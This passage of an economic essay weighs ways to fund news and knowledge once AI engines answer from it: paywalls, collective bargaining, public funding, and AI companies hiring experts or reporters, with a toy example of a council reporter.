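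Paywalls and secrecy protect producers by restoring noise, since people who haven't paid can no longer learn everything others found out. This protection is weak for news. The same audit found that AI systems covered 64% of paywalled content, compared with 70% of free content, mostly because they found the paywalled stories elsewhere. A paywall works better when subscribers have a reason to keep the information to themselves, as investors do when they buy an analyst's report on a supermarket chain. Noema's *The AI-Powered Web Is Eating Itself* warns that, over time, paywalls and exclusive licences shrink the freely available material that both people and future AI systems depend on.

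Collective bargaining helps newspapers because an engine can usually replace one newspaper with another, but it has fewer alternatives if most of them negotiate together. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to her contribution to society, which would remove the originality penalty. They assume that the intermediary knows what each contribution is worth. Nobody knows that in practice, so the Internet Licensing Collective has to rely on counts of use and credit.

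Sellers who agree on a price may also break competition law. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want governments to clarify when sellers can legally bargain as a group. They argue that without collective bargaining, mainly large companies will be able to profit from new information, because they can keep it private or exploit it at scale. But a powerful group could charge so much that AI companies use less of the knowledge or pass the cost on to users.

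Public funding comes closest to Arrow's ideal, because it can pay for the work while leaving the results free to use. Covering the council would cost each of the 1,000 tenants 0.5 in tax, and each would get information worth 10. An engine could not undermine that arrangement by taking the newspaper's readers. But a reporter whose salary depends on the council may hesitate to investigate it, so the money would have to come through a body the council doesn't control. Funders can also end up paying for volume, for example when a grant committee counts an applicant's papers instead of reading them.

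AI companies already pay people to produce some knowledge directly. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) mentions Mercor, a start-up that connects AI companies with experts who help train their models. An AI company could also hire its own council reporter, but it would face the same problem as the five companies that each earned 60 from a report costing 100 to sustain. To stop competitors from using her work, it might give her findings only to its own customers. A tenant who used another engine would then learn nothing about the meeting, and the next reporter would have no public report to build on.
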